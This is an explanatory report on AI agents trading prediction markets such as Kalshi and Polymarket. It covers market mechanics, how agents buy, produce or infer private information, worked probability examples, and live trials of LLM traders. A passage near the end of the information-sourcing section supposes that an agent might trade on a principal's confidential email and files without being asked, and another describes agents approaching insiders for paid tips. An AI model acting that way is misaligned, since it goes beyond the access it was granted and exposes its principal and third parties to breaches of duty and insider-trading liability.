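# AI agents that trade prediction markets on private information

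## How prediction markets work and what an AI trading agent is

On a prediction market, people trade event contracts, whose payoff depends on a future event such as an election, an inflation figure or a basketball game. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens before a set date and nothing if it does not. A "No" contract does the reverse. Registered US exchanges have listed event contracts since 1992, but the number and variety grew sharply only from 2021, when exchanges expanded beyond commodities, financial indices and economic statistics to Oscar winners, album releases, elections and sport.

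Traders make money in these markets when their estimate of an event's probability is more accurate than the one implied by the market price. Private information, meaning any fact or estimate that is not publicly available, is therefore worth money. AI agents, as well as people, can now seek it. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that gathers information, makes decisions and acts (in this case, by trading) without a person approving each step.

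### One trade, and why its price is a probability

The Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) uses the example of a "Yes" contract priced at 40 cents. A trader who buys 100 of them pays $40, and someone else pays $60 for 100 "No" contracts at 60 cents each. One of the two will collect the combined $100.

| Position | Cost | Event happens | Event does not happen |
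|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "Yes" at $0.40 | $40 | $60 profit | $40 loss |
| 100 "No" at $0.60 | $60 | $60 loss | $40 profit |

Now let p be the true probability of the event. Before fees, one "Yes" contract earns on average

p × 0.60 − (1 − p) × 0.40 = p − 0.40 dollars.

When a "Yes" contract costs 40 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 50% expects to make 10 cents on each one and buys. A trader who puts the chance at 30% expects to make the same amount on each "No" contract. Buying "Yes" pushes the price up, and buying "No" pushes it down. At 40 cents, 40% is the only probability at which neither side expects a profit, so a price that has stabilized there suggests a 40% chance.

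Reading the price as a probability is an approximation. The Congressional Research Service applies it to liquid markets, which have enough trading for disagreement to show up in the price. Fees distort the price slightly, and so does the wait for payment, since few people will tie up 90 cents for years to earn ten. Some traders also overpay for long shots. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, that one group of institutions makes its money by taking the other side of those trades.

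By the same arithmetic, a 40-cent contract is worth 70 cents on average to a trader who learns that the true chance is 70%, an expected return of 75%. If the trader knows for certain that the event will happen, the return is 150%. The holder of an event contract knows exactly how much it will pay if the event happens, and usually the latest date it can pay, whereas a company insider who buys shares before good news still has to guess how far the share price will rise.

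### Order books, market makers, fees and settlement

Most trading on the large venues runs through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. For example, *kalshi scraper*, a public dataset of listings from the US exchange Kalshi, includes a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. In April 2026, the best offer to buy "Yes" appears to have been 10 cents and the best offer to sell it 13 cents. The offer to buy "Yes" at 10 cents is also an offer to sell "No" at 90, and the offer to sell "Yes" at 13 is also an offer to buy "No" at 87, since each pair of prices adds up to a dollar.

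Every offer covers a limited number of contracts. Suppose sellers offer 200 "Yes" contracts at 40 cents and another 300 at 43. A trader who wants 500 at once pays $80 for the first batch and $129 for the second, an average of 41.8 cents each. The next buyer then faces a higher price. The profit a trader can make from better information is therefore limited by how many contracts are available at favorable prices.

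Market makers are the traders who keep offers standing on both sides. They earn the gap between the two prices, 3 cents in the Mars example, and mostly try to keep their own holdings balanced. Their great hazard is adverse selection, the loss from dealing with someone better informed. (Some prediction markets replace the order book with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price.)

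Venues also charge fees. Sacra's *Kalshi at $3.5B/year*, an investor research report from mid-2026, put the average fee on event contracts at about 1.2% for Kalshi and 0.67% for its main rival, Polymarket. Polymarket charged no fee on contracts about geopolitics and world events, where a government secret is worth most, so fees did not reduce the profit of a trader who held one.

Settlement is the decision on whether the event happened. It follows the contract's written rule, which can differ from its title. The Mars contract's title gives a deadline in 2099, but under its rule Musk must arrive before that date or his death, whichever comes first. Kalshi applies the rule itself, normally using a named source. On Polymarket's offshore venue, a disputed result can go to a vote among holders of a crypto token.

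### Kalshi, Polymarket and what each reveals about traders

Kalshi is a designated contract market, a derivatives exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC claims exclusive authority over event contracts on such exchanges, though US states are contesting in court how much authority that leaves them. Polymarket began as a trading venue on a blockchain, a shared public ledger of transactions. It left the United States after a 2022 CFTC enforcement case that cost it a $1.4 million penalty, according to The Block's *Polymarket activity rebounds to new highs while Kalshi dominates in volume*. It now runs both Polymarket US, which operates under CFTC regulation, and the older international venue, which does not. The Pew Research Center notes that Americans can reach the international venue by disguising their location with a VPN.

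The two kinds of venue differ most in who can see what information about trades. A registered exchange must keep audit trails and watch for prohibited trading, and its records tie trades to users. *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kalshi has extended these controls. In March 2026 it began screening to stop politicians from trading on their own campaigns, and athletes and referees from trading on their own leagues. In June it said it would require employment verification for certain contracts. But outsiders cannot look up who made a particular Kalshi trade.

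A public ledger shows every trade on offshore Polymarket and the address of the wallet that made it, so a journalist or an academic can follow one wallet's whole history. Outsiders can therefore spot a suspicious trade but can't tell who made it, because the address has no name attached. On Kalshi, the people best placed to notice a suspicious trade work for the exchange or its regulator.

Trading has shifted heavily towards regulated platforms. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026) counted $114.8 billion of contracts on Kalshi between 20 October and 18 November 2026, 76% of the volume it tracks. Polymarket US had 11% and the offshore venue 4%. In April, the offshore venue's volume was still about seven times that of Polymarket US, at $9 billion against $1.3 billion. DeFi Rate's *Volume Report* gives a total of $120.7 billion across all platforms in October, up 64% from September.

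These headline figures overstate what buyers spent because they count each contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. Buyers paid $25.4 billion for Kalshi's $114.8 billion in contracts, or about 22 cents a contract. The gap comes largely from combos, which are bets that pay only if several events all turn out as chosen and often sell for a few cents. DeFi Rate's daily figures for Kalshi add up to about $14.8 billion at face value in April and $97.8 billion in October, a more than sixfold increase. Measured in dollars paid, the increase was about fourfold, from $5.5 billion to $22 billion.

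Combos and sports contracts made up about 85% of Kalshi's face-value volume in the month to 20 November, Chernikova reports. Politics came to $1.6 billion in a period that included the US midterm elections, economic statistics to $102 million, "mention" contracts on what public figures will say to $44 million, and individual companies to $1.1 million. Political trading also rises and falls with the election calendar. Radde (2026) found $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on those of 2024 and about $3.1 billion so far on those of 2028, in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*. Many of the contracts whose outcome could depend on one official's or employee's secret therefore have little trading, which makes a large trade in them hard to hide.

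An average of 4 million separate Kalshi markets had trades each day, and the average trade was about $50. No human staff can follow 4 million markets, and few people would spend an hour researching a $50 position. Software can do both if it is cheap enough to run. Kalshi also told Chernikova that, excluding market makers, 822 institutional accounts traded $26.3 billion in October, up from 312 accounts and $622.7 million in April.

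### The parts of an AI trading agent

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes agents that gather private information, reason about the steps a task needs, carry them out with outside tools, and evaluate the result. To trade, such an agent needs five components.

The model, usually a large language model, reads and reasons. Data sources supply it with prices, news, filings or paid feeds. Tools are the functions it can call, such as a web search, a program that runs code, or a command that places an order. The account holds the money and belongs to the principal, the person or firm that deploys the agent and takes its profits. Permissions set what the agent may do with the account: which products it may trade, how much it may spend, and whether a person must approve an order first.

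Suppose a principal tells such an agent to look for mispriced contracts on economic statistics. The agent reads a contract's settlement rule to find out which official release will decide it. It then collects information relevant to that release and calculates the probability of "Yes" as, say, 55%. If "Yes" is on offer in the order book at 42 cents, the expected gain is 13 cents a contract before fees. The agent checks how many contracts are on offer and how much it may spend, places the order, and revises its estimate as news arrives.

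Fixed-rule bots are much older than AI agents. The programmer of such a bot specifies every input and response in advance, such as buying below 35 cents and selling above 45. The bot can be very fast, but it uses only the information that someone chose. An agent with a goal selects its own inputs and may find a source its principal never thought of. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means the principal may not know what information a trade was based on.

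The distinction is less clear in practice, because an agent can write a fixed-rule strategy, test it on past prices and leave it running. Many products also have only some of the five parts. The asset manager Franklin Templeton told Chernikova that it feeds prediction-market prices to an "agentic analyst" that informs its investment views. The firm takes no positions on the outcomes of specific events, so its system gathers information from these markets but does not trade on them.

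### Connecting an agent to an account

Until 2026, giving an AI model control of a brokerage account generally required some programming skill. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026), one of the largest US retail brokers, began letting customers connect agents of their choice through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. The agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. The customer gets an alert for each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At launch, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood listed event contracts among the products "coming soon".

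Robinhood's safeguards leave it to the customer to oversee the agent's judgement. Its support staff can review what a customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did, so there is a record of both. But Robinhood states in the same announcement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer bears all the risk of the agents' orders.

Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the company then announced agents built into its own app, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. By default, the customer must approve each trade. The product is an AI agent in the full sense only when the customer turns this requirement off. A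 planned feature called Loops would turn a strategy into a standing instruction that runs around the clock.

Robinhood already sends prediction markets much of their business. Sacra put its share of Kalshi's volume at 25%. Bomey (2026) reported in *Robinhood expands prediction markets despite legal uncertainty* that the company was still expanding in event contracts in September. If Robinhood lets AI agents trade these contracts, its customers will need no technical skill to have an agent trade for them.

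Kalshi and Polymarket both already publish programming interfaces that let software read the order book and place orders, and an AI model can use these as readily as a conventional bot can. On Kalshi, the software trades with a key that belongs to a customer whose identity has been verified, whereas on Polymarket's offshore venue it signs orders from a crypto wallet, which a program can create by itself in seconds.

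### Buying, producing and inferring information

An agent with an account still needs a reason to think the price is wrong. It can get one in three ways.

An AI trading agent can buy information that somebody already holds. Consumers can now do this legitimately through Robinhood's app store for agents, which offers trackers of congressional trading and corporate lobbying at $10 a month and weather models at $5, with satellite imagery planned at $10. An agent could also pay a person for a confidential fact, and whether that is lawful depends largely on what duty the seller owed to the source.

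An AI trading agent can produce information that did not exist before. Samuel and colleagues give privately commissioned polls and proprietary research as examples, and argue that trading profits pay for such work. Polls are expensive, so commissioning one makes sense only if the market is deep enough for the agent to recover the cost.

An agent can also infer a hidden fact by combining public facts that nobody has put together. This requires no seller and no new data. The main cost is computing time, so inference is the only method that might be profitable even in a market where the typical trade is $50.

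## How an agent can buy or produce private information

The best-documented case of a trader producing private information for a prediction market comes from the 2024 US presidential election. The trader was a person, but an agent would have to take nearly all the same steps.

### Théo's neighbor polls

A French former bank trader using the pseudonym Théo told The Wall Street Journal before the 2024 election (*The Trump Betting Whale Speaks Out*) that he had begun that August by betting several million dollars on Donald Trump through a Polymarket account called Fredi9999. Trump and Kamala Harris had roughly even chances on the site at the time. Théo's reasons were public: many polls had underestimated Trump in 2016 and 2020, and he believed some Trump voters were still hiding their choice from pollsters.

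To measure these "shy" voters, Théo borrowed a method from academic research, asking people how those around them would vote. A handful of public polls had tried this in September. Harris's support was several points lower when respondents described their neighbors than when they described themselves, according to the Journal's account, quoted in the blog post *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024). On 15 October he emailed the polling firm YouGov to ask for a survey of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin within seven days, according to Nocera's interview for The Free Press, *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*. YouGov did not know that he was betting.

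Packer (2024) republished the interview in full, including the results. YouGov questioned about 1,200 people per state.

| State | "Who will you vote for?" | "Who will your neighbors vote for?" |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Harris 49–46 | Trump 52–37 |
| Pennsylvania | Harris 49–47 | Trump 52–37 |
| Wisconsin | Trump 48–47 | Trump 52–36 |

With samples of that size, chance can shift a lead by five or six points, so the direct question's results were too close to call in all three states. The neighbor question showed Trump clearly ahead in all of them. He won each state by less than two points, so the neighbor question picked the right winner but overstated his lead by at least 13 points. The direct question was within five points of the actual margin in each state. Ashley Grosse, who ran the survey at YouGov, did not know why the two answers differed so much, but suggested that Democrats in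 Michigan may often live in mixed neighborhoods and know that many of their neighbors vote Republican.

Théo's arithmetic was weaker than his result. He gave Trump a 60% chance in each state and reasoned that Harris, who needed all three, had at best a 10% chance of winning the presidency. If the states were independent, her chance would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. But similar states tend to swing together, and if these three always did, it would be 40%. His estimate of 90% for Trump therefore depended on treating the states as almost unrelated. He was also reassured that the poll "aligned perfectly" with Polymarket's prices of 55 to 60 cents. A 52–37 split gives Trump 58% of those who named a candidate, but that is a share of votes, while the price reflects his chance of winning. Théo was also one of the largest buyers on Polymarket, so his own trades may have influenced the price.

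Théo had staked $30 million before he contacted YouGov and raised this to $80 million after seeing the results, so the poll can have influenced at most the last $50 million. Estimates of his profit depend on how many accounts were his. Bloomberg first calculated $48 million. Bloomberg Law's *New Analysis Boosts Trump Whale's Polymarket Haul to $85 Million* (2024) later reported that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, had linked as many as 11 accounts to him, for a profit of more than $85 million. Another Chainalysis count, reported by The Block, was nine accounts and a profit of nearly $79 million. The $85 million figure matches what Théo told Nocera. The Journal confirmed that he controlled one of the accounts by asking him to place a small bet on whether Taylor Swift would announce a pregnancy, but it could not establish whose money he was using.

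One win is weak evidence that the method works, since a trader who backed Trump in October without a poll would also have won. But the case shows that a private individual can commission a survey, get the results in about two weeks and trade on them before anyone else sees them.

### What an agent can do in a poll

An agent could have found the same research, written the questionnaire, worked out the sample size, drafted the email to YouGov and analyzed the answers. But Théo's deal also involved a video meeting with a firm that knew his real name. A polling company needs a client who can sign a contract and be liable for the bill, so an agent has to hire one in its principal's name.

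Self-service recruitment sites need less negotiation. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that designed a psychology experiment, set it up on the recruitment site Prolific, collected data from 288 participants and wrote up the results. People gave ethical approval, launched the study and oversaw it. Running the system cost about $114 per project and took 17 hours on average. Paying the participants cost about $4,500, or nearly $16 each.

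Several of the researchers work for the company that owns the system, and this demonstration used memory and mental-rotation tests, whereas a trader would want to ask about voting intentions. The agents did the work of a research team for about 2.5% of the total cost, and the rest went to the respondents. Better models can reduce the cost of the agents further, but not the payments to respondents. A short poll would take less of each respondent's time than these tests did, but a political poll also needs a sample that resembles the electorate, which the 288 online volunteers do not.

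Agents could also save money by relying on other people's polls, but then they have to check who made them. In August 2026 a 21-year-old released invented polls under the name Median Strategies. News organizations and the mayor of Los Angeles shared the figures as real, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (2026). Kalshi said its markets barely reacted. An agent that automatically traded on every new poll would have lost money to traders who ignored this one.

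### When information is worth its price

An agent can calculate whether a poll is worth buying before paying for it. Suppose a "Yes" contract costs 40 cents and the agent also puts the chance of the event at 40%, so it has no reason to trade. It can buy a poll that is right 80% of the time, both when the event will happen and when it won't.

In 100 such situations, the event happens in 40, and the poll is positive in 32 of those. The poll is also wrongly positive in 12 of the other 60. So 32 of the 44 positive results are correct, and a positive poll raises the estimate to 32/44, or 0.727. The event still happens after 8 of the 56 negative results, so a negative poll lowers the estimate to 8/56, or 0.143.

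| Poll result | How often | New estimate | Trade | Expected gain per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 44% | 0.727 | Buy "Yes" at $0.40 | $0.327 |
| Negative | 56% | 0.143 | Buy "No" at $0.60 | $0.257 |

Weighting each gain by how often it occurs gives the value of the poll:

0.44 × 0.327 + 0.56 × 0.257 = $0.288 per contract.

An agent that spends $5,000 on a poll needs to trade about 17,400 contracts to recover that cost, before fees. The trade would take about $7,000 if the agent buys "Yes" or $10,400 if it buys "No".

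When the trader starts out agreeing with the market, the same sum reduces to 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1), where p is the price and q is how often the poll is right. A poll that is right only 60% of the time is worth 9.6 cents a contract, so the trader needs 52,000 contracts, and a poll that is right half the time is worth nothing. A poll is also worth more when the contract's price is near 50 cents. At a price of 5 cents, even the 80% poll is worth less than 6 cents a contract.

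The number of contracts a trader needs to cover the cost of information is proportional to that cost. A $500 source requires about 1,740 contracts, while a $5 source requires 18, or about $7 worth of "Yes". A trader who buys information can therefore still trade in small markets, provided that the information is very cheap and really is that accurate.

So far the trader could buy any quantity at 40 cents. Suppose instead that every 1,000 contracts push the price one cent against the buyer. After a positive poll, the trader makes the most by buying until "Yes" reaches 72.7 cents. The expected profit falls from 33 cents on the first contract to nothing on the last, for a total of about $5,360. After a negative poll, the most the trader can expect to make is about $3,310. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is $4,200, so a $5,000 poll loses money however much the trader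 buys. If every 100 contracts move the price a cent, the poll is worth $420. That would cover the running costs of Wehr and colleagues' system but not the cost of its participants.

Many real markets are at least this thin. KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* reports an analysis of more than 21,000 markets on the 2026 congressional elections, where traders had bet about $220 million by 30 September. (Radde's $2.7 billion covers a longer period and more elections.) The average market had drawn about $10,500, and most of the money went into markets on who would win, so many of the others were barely traded. A $7,000 purchase would equal two-thirds of all the money bet in the average market. However, one poll can inform bets on several contracts. Only 16% of these markets were on who would win a race, while 58% were on the margin of victory, and a poll helps predict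 both. Théo likewise used his survey to bet on the presidency, the popular vote and individual states.

The 80% is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. The researchers whose work inspired Théo had found that asking people how their social circles would vote predicted the US popular vote in 2016 and 2020 better than asking how they would vote themselves, and the method had similar success in four European elections. Six elections are a short record for estimating a method's accuracy, and an agent can't extend it with faster computation.

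### Buying data one request at a time

A data seller can collect data once and sell it to thousands of customers, which is how Robinhood's app store can offer weather models for $5 a month. But if enough subscribers trade on the same feed, the price already reflects it and the next subscriber gains little. *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info?* (Jindra and Golemac, 2026) summarizes the classic economic argument that prices become informative because some traders pay for information and trade on it. Exclusive data keeps its value longer but normally comes with a negotiated license, which a person has to sign.

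An agent can now make small purchases without a person approving each one, as long as someone has put money in its wallet beforehand. The most widely used method is x402, a protocol that attaches a payment to a web request. The agent requests data from a server, which replies with a price. The agent then signs a payment in a stablecoin, a crypto token that tracks the dollar, and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, and the server releases the data. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) lists three other standards with overlapping purposes, one from Google, one from OpenAI and Stripe, and one from Stripe and the payments company Tempo. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the Stripe and Tempo standard settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, at an average of 22 cents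 a payment.

The x402 payment protocol works, but its payment totals overstate independent purchases. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the protocol's main blockchain, between September 2025 and June 2026. More than half of the value moved between wallets that were paying themselves or passing money around a closed loop. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to named services in the protocol's catalog. Independent purchases could be as high as $20.3 million, because many recipients are unidentified.

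A payment to a real seller may also come from an ordinary script, which leaves the same record as an AI agent. Hodge tried to tell the two apart by looking for payers that seemed to be making choices, for example by paying varying amounts. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the plausible commerce passed this test, and Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That may be too low, because an agent that buys the same weather report every morning would look like a script. Even several times as much would be tiny next to the $22 billion that buyers spent on Kalshi in October.

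There is also little worth buying. Ling and colleagues found that the catalog's 25,163 listings led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10. The clearest example of routine use is in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* by a16z crypto, an investor in the field. It describes a seller of sales leads whose customers' agents request the data and pay for it automatically. A trading agent could buy information the same way, but it would first need a seller whose information moves a market.

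### Hiring experts and observers

Some information exists only in an expert's head or at a particular place. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people to gather it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains that an agent can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate, book one, and put the fee in escrow until the task is complete. The agent can do this through the Model Context Protocol, which also connects agents to Robinhood accounts. The tasks on offer include taking photos and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

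An agent could pay a meteorologist for an hour of advice about a storm. It could also send someone to a speech that isn't being broadcast, to listen for the phrase on which a "mention" contract depends. The agent can write the questions and compare the answers with the market price, but it needs a person to provide the expertise or attend the speech. Preferably, another person would check that the expert isn't passing on an employer's secrets.

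RentAHuman received far more publicity than use. One of its founders claims on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator that it had 500,000 users within two weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* counted 303 public job listings on 20 February, some with places for many workers. A reporter who tried to find work there earlier that month earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026).

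By the end of May there were more listings, but most did not come from agents. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks, all but one on RentAHuman. The sites labeled the requester as human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72, and those 72 came from only 20 account names. The labels are partly self-reported, and more than half of the tasks had already been cancelled. Nearly half of the 779 tasks required some action in the physical world, so there is demand for this kind of labor. But the study covers what requesters advertised, so it cannot show how many tasks were completed. Two competing sites were almost empty when YeckehZaare checked again in August.

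False reports are another difficulty, because an agent that pays for one loses the fee and then loses more money by trading on it. To guard against this, requesters required a photo in 37% of the tasks and some proof of location in 11%. Sensors avoid part of the problem, because an agent can read an installed camera or thermometer around the clock without help. The agent needs a person only to install the sensor, repair it and get permission to put it there.

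### Tips, and files the principal already has

Insiders can supply better information than polls, often for free. A campaign worker in the southern United States told NPR (2026) that they had heard about an unreleased poll showing their candidate well ahead. The worker thought the poll was wrong because it did not match the campaign's own numbers. But the candidate was behind by double digits on one market, and the poll was bound to change that. The worker and several colleagues bought contracts, waited for the poll to be published and sold at a profit. A tip can be profitable even when it is misleading about the event, if it correctly predicts what other traders will soon read.

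An agent could search for people likely to have inside information, write to them and offer money. It could also compare a tip with the current price and place an order within seconds. But insiders would probably risk their jobs by talking, and an approach from unknown software gives them little reason to do so. The agent also has few ways to tell a real insider from someone who wants to sell a contract at an inflated price. The CFTC's head of enforcement has warned that trading on information learned at work will probably breach a duty, according to *Prediction Markets*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

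The same campaign worker later saw internal polling that convinced them the candidate would win, and put the winnings back into the market. The information came through the worker's job, so nobody had to pass on a tip. Many principals are in a similar position without thinking of themselves as insiders. Their email and shared folders may hold sales figures, draft announcements or a client's plans, and they may have given an agent access to all of it for ordinary office work.

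If that agent can also trade, it needs no seller, respondents or payment system. This is the only route on which an agent can complete every step alone, from finding the fact to placing the order. The information costs nothing, so by the earlier arithmetic it is worth using even for a single contract. An agent told to look for mispriced contracts might use those files without the principal suggesting it, unless the principal has blocked its access to them.

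## How agents infer hidden facts from public data

An agent without access to confidential files may still work out a secret from public facts. Companies preparing a merger keep it quiet, but they fly executives to meetings and reschedule events, and some of this leaves public traces. A single trace proves little, so the agent has to combine several and decide how much each one should change its estimate.

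### Combining clues about a merger

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Company A announces by 30 June that it is buying Company B, and "Yes" costs 10 cents. The agent has no better starting point than the market's 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of each clue:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the clue if a deal is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not).

Flight-tracking data show that Company A's jet visited Company B's home city twice in a week. From past mergers, the agent estimates that this happens 30% of the time when a deal is coming and 5% of the time when it isn't. The visits are six times as likely if there is a deal, so the odds of one rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or from 10% to 40%. Company B then postpones its investor day without giving a reason, which is further evidence of a deal. Finally, a property record shows that Company B has renewed its headquarters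 lease for ten years, which is evidence against one.

| Clue | Chance if a deal is coming | Chance if not | Ratio | New odds | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights | 30% | 5% | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Investor day postponed | 40% | 10% | 4 | 24 to 9 | 73% |
| Lease renewed | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 12 to 9 | 57% |

If "Yes" still costs 10 cents, the agent expects to make 47 cents a contract, and nobody has told it anything in confidence.

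The probability of a deal before the agent sees any clues matters as much as the clues themselves. If it had been 1%, the same three clues would have raised it only to 11%. This is a problem for an agent that searches widely, because most of the companies it checks are not about to merge. Among 1,000 pairs of companies with no deal coming, about 50 would show the same flight pattern by chance.

The calculation also assumes that other traders have not noticed the clues. If the 10-cent price already reflects the flights, the agent counts them twice.

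### Counting one clue as two

Suppose the agent next learns that Company A's finance chief pulled out of a conference. On its own, this is also six times as likely if a deal is coming as if one isn't. Multiplying the odds by six again gives 72 to 9, or a probability of 89%.

But the finance chief missed the conference because he was on the jet. Once the agent knows about the flights, his absence is equally likely whether he went to negotiate a supply contract or a merger. The correct ratio is 1, and the estimate should stay at 57%. If "Yes" has since risen to 70 cents, the agent buys it expecting to gain 19 cents a contract, but on average it will lose 13 cents.

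To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the agent has to estimate how likely each new clue is given the clues it has already counted. News coverage makes this difficult because ten articles about a merger may all repeat one anonymous source.

The same error can make a lucky trader look skilled. Five winning bets on one election are closer to one correct prediction than to five. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, simulated this problem while looking for skilled traders on Polymarket. Their test's false discovery rate (roughly, the share of traders labeled skilled who were only lucky) was about 0.5% when the test accounted for related events, and between 12.5% and 39.4% when it treated them as independent.

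### Reading other people's trades

Agents can also find clues in other people's trades, especially on Polymarket's offshore venue, which has a public ledger. In the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, six newly created wallets bought "Yes" for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). An agent watching the ledger could have seen those purchases as they happened.

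How much should such a purchase change the agent's estimate? Suppose one in five large purchases by new wallets comes from an insider who knows that the event will happen, while the other buyers know no more than the market. With "Yes" at 10 cents, the chance of the event is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

The agent should be willing to pay up to 28 cents. If only one in fifty of these buyers is an insider, the figure is less than 12 cents, and fees and the gap between buying and selling prices could use up the gain. The share of insiders is hard to estimate because the well-known cases are the ones where the new wallet won, and few people write about new customers who bet on a long shot and lost. The agent also has to decide quickly. The main practical question in *ForesightFlow* (2026) is whether an outsider can detect informed trading while the market is still open.

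An agent can infer more from a wallet with a long history. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, studied Hyperliquid, a crypto futures exchange that publishes the wallet behind every order. Zhai scored 2,314 wallets by how far the price moved in their favor in the ten seconds after they traded. The rankings from one ten-day period and the next had a correlation of 0.52, so some wallets were consistently better informed or faster than others. Adding the top wallets' activity to a standard model raised the share of one-second price movements it explained from 10.9% to 12.3%. A language model that takes minutes to reason about each trade would be too slow to use a signal that lasts for seconds, though a fixed-rule bot could use it. Event contracts also trade far less often than these futures, so a wallet may take months to build a useful record.

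### Copying a suspected insider

The simplest way to use this information is to buy whatever a successful wallet buys. Jia and Sun tried it with real money on Polymarket in October 2026. Their program spent $1 copying each trade by wallets with profitable records, if it could buy within five minutes and for no more than 5 cents above the original price.

The program's 20 purchases lost $3.04, or about 15%. It paid more than the wallet it was copying in 13 of the 20 cases, and the median delay before its purchase appeared on the blockchain was 112 seconds. But in the ten trades described in detail, higher prices and fees together cost only about 3% of the money spent, so most of the loss probably came from copying bets that lost. Twenty trades are too few to rule out bad luck. A larger simulation, with 283 copied purchases, made $44, but one trade on the cryptocurrency Ether made $56, so the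 rest lost about $12 overall.

Some wallets showed skill that other traders could copy. Compared with other wallets, those that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next. The pattern weakened when Jia and Sun left out wallets with zero profit in the earlier week.

Copying can make a price move faster, but it adds no new information about the event. Suppose an insider's purchases raise the price from 10 cents to 20, and followers then push it to 60. If the insider is right, the followers have made the price more accurate sooner than the insider's purchases alone would have. But the followers know only that somebody bought. If that person was guessing and guessed wrong, they have pushed the price another 40 cents in the wrong direction. An agent that arrives later and sees fifty buyers may mistake them for fifty independent opinions, and so count the same evidence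 more than once.

### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems, working as a team, now forecast about as accurately as a team of professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professional team led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 its lead had been 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places. Selecting the bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 finished about 12 points per question behind the professionals.

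People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the cup (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Luck plays a large part in any contest of this size, but the result is consistent with Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compared AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

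To profit, a trader must do more than match a good forecaster, because the market price already combines the views of many forecasters, some of whom may also use AI.

### What happened when AI agents traded

In *Prediction Arena*, the longest of the live trials described here, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, consult its notes and place orders without human approval. From 9 February, the models also traded real money on Polymarket. The Kalshi returns below come from account balances, so they include fees.

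| Model | Kalshi trades | Winning share of settled Kalshi positions | Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | no trades |

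All six models lost money on Kalshi, but the trial was narrow. They could trade only 29 series of contracts there, and weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. The models could search the web but had no specialist weather feed. The study had no human traders or simple rule-based bots for comparison, so it can't show whether other traders would have done better in the same markets. Newer models have since replaced all six. The researchers tested four of the replacements with simulated money, but the test lasted only three days, which is too short to show anything.

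Positions in an agent's portfolio can also depend on one another, as clues can. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in one session, when several related positions settled against it. A limit of 15% of the account per market did not prevent this, because the positions were in different markets.

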